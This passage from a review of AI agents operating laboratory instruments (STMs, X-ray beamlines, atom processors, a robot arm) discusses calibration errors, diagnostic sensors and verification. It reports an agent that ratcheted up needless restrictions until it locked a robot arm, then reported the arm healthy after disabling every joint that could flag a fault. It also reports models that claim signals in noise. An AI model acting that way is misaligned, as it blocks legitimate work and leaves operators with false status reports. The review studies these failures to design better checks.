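where Δ is an offset that the experimenter chooses and δ is the error in the calibrated resonance. With Δ at 1.5 megahertz and an error of 0.6, the oscillation appears at either 0.9 or 2.1 megahertz. The agent was looking for weak signs of carbon-13 nuclei near the defect, so an unexpected frequency could easily mislead it.

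In one project of about 22 hours, every microwave frequency the agent requested was within range, but it located a resonance by taking the lowest measured point instead of fitting a curve. That point can be off by half the spacing between measurements even in perfect data, and by more in noisy data. The error came partly from a safeguard, a note in the agent's memory against treating a successful curve fit as proof that a resonance existed. The agent read the note too broadly and stopped using fits to locate the resonance. It overlooked the error until a person suggested the possibility.

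Unlike the bent tip, this mistake could be found from the agent's own records. Isogawa and colleagues gave three models the project files as they stood at five moments in the experiment, and counted how often the models suggested a calibration error. In a second test, the models had to decide whether each of 96 measurements contained a resonance, and 24 did. The models ran at four levels of reasoning effort.

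| Model | Suspected the calibration, lowest effort to best result | Reported a resonance that wasn't there, lowest to highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7 to 20 of 100 runs | 1% to 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 to 34 of 100 runs | 15% to 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 to 55 of 100 runs | 27% to 45% |

More reasoning made the models better at flagging a possible hidden cause but also more likely to report a signal in noise. The same was generally true of newer models compared with older ones. When the models had to calculate how strong a real signal should be before deciding whether one was present, false reports fell to between 0 and 4% for all three. Later models may well find the calibration error more often, but a laboratory could require this calculation with any model.

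### Adding sensors and markers

Cheng and colleagues want instruments to provide more diagnostic readings and essential controls, a clear record of what each action did, and automatic verification and recovery. The Model Hardware Standard could pass such readings to an agent, but only if the instrument takes them.

A position sensor would have exposed the jammed motor quickly. *Long-range Scanning Tunneling Microscope for the study of nanostructures on insulating substrates* (2013) describes an STM with one metal plate on each moving slider and another on the body. As the slider moves, the overlap between the plates changes their capacitance (the charge they hold per volt), which gives the slider's position to within a micrometre over a range of 5 millimetres. At a normal 50 nanometres per step, a hundred steps should move the slider 5 micrometres, so a sensor like this could reveal a jam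 after a hundred steps instead of thousands. *Needle in a haystack* (2024) describes a low-temperature force microscope with similar sensors for all three directions.

These sensors need extra wiring and a precise measuring instrument, and a microscope built without the sensors may have no room for their plates. Another option is to mark the sample. *Topography-based navigation in a millikelvin scanning tunneling microscope using binary-encoded position markers* (2026) describes an STM that finds its position from coded patterns on the surface. Moving the sample to navigate can still warm the microscope by a few tenths of a degree, so the experimenters prefer to do it before the final cooling.

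In *AIMS*, Qiu, Suh and colleagues (2026) used markers to help an agent locate a microscope's probe. The microscope scans this sharp probe over a very cold sample and measures how the sample responds to microwaves. Cooling can shift the probe by hundreds of micrometres, so the team covered the chip with small gold triangles that point towards the sample. The agent scans a patch of the chip, and software compares the scan with a photograph to estimate the probe's position and the uncertainty of that estimate.

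In one test the agent started about 500 micrometres from the centre and came within 150 micrometres of it in six scans. The third scan gave a wrong position because the probe had pulled back from debris. The agent flagged the estimate as highly uncertain and explained the cause. Each move was limited to 100 micrometres so that a bad estimate couldn't carry the probe beyond the markers. The search took about four hours, compared with about ten when a person directed it.

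Qiu and colleagues tested one instrument, and their agent's instructions included possible remedies for poor position estimates, whereas nobody had prepared Cheng and colleagues' agent for a jam. Markers are also better suited to devices made on a chip than to a crystal like iron telluride, which is usually split open to expose a clean surface.

Some diagnostics need no new hardware. Matching impurities in the STM's live images from before and after the moves revealed the 6.5-nanometre shift. After thousands of steps by a working motor, none of the same impurities should still be in view. A short program could make this comparison after every long move and stop the motor if the view hadn't changed. Photographing each tip before loading it would be even simpler.

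### Confirming that an action worked

Reading a setting back is weak evidence that it took effect. In the X-ray experiments at Brookhaven, Luthra and colleagues set the minimum distance between measurements to 0.01 millimetres, and an agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed in a plot that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and another agent found and fixed the fault in the program. The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a value that was wrong by a factor of ten. These examples come from three experiments with one scientist, but they suggest that it helps to have someone check the results as well as the settings.

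*Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a quantum processor in Beijing built from individual atoms. To align a laser, the agent measures the beam's effect on the atoms across the array and moves a motorised mirror by a limited amount. It then reads the motor's position to confirm the move and measures the atoms again to see how the beam's effect has changed. If a required check fails, the agent stops and asks a person.

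Over 90 days the system logged 877 tasks, by far the longest record among these experiments. People started the work and supervised the system, and Guo and colleagues present it as a feasibility test, with no controlled comparison against conventional operation. The second measurement of the atoms is the more valuable check, because a mirror can move exactly as commanded and still leave the beam in the wrong place, but it takes instrument time after every step.

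A second agent can help check the first agent's reasoning. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), one agent rejected the first design of a diamond experiment, and another proposed redesigning it instead of giving up. The revised design met the criteria. But several agents that rely on the same readings can all miss something the sensors don't measure.

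Automatic recovery can also go too far. *Octopus Protocol* (2026) describes an agent controlling a robot arm whose elbow motor was running hot. The agent sensibly limited the motor's force and running time. Over the next two and a half hours, it kept tightening the limits and never relaxed them, because each check started from a summary of the previous ones. Its diagnosis grew from one hot joint to broken gears, tiny cracks and a risk of fire, and it shut down three joints and locked the arm. For the last hour and 27 minutes, it reported that the arm was healthy because it had disabled every joint that could report a fault. An agent that repairs an instrument should therefore have to confirm the repair with at least one sensor it can't switch off.
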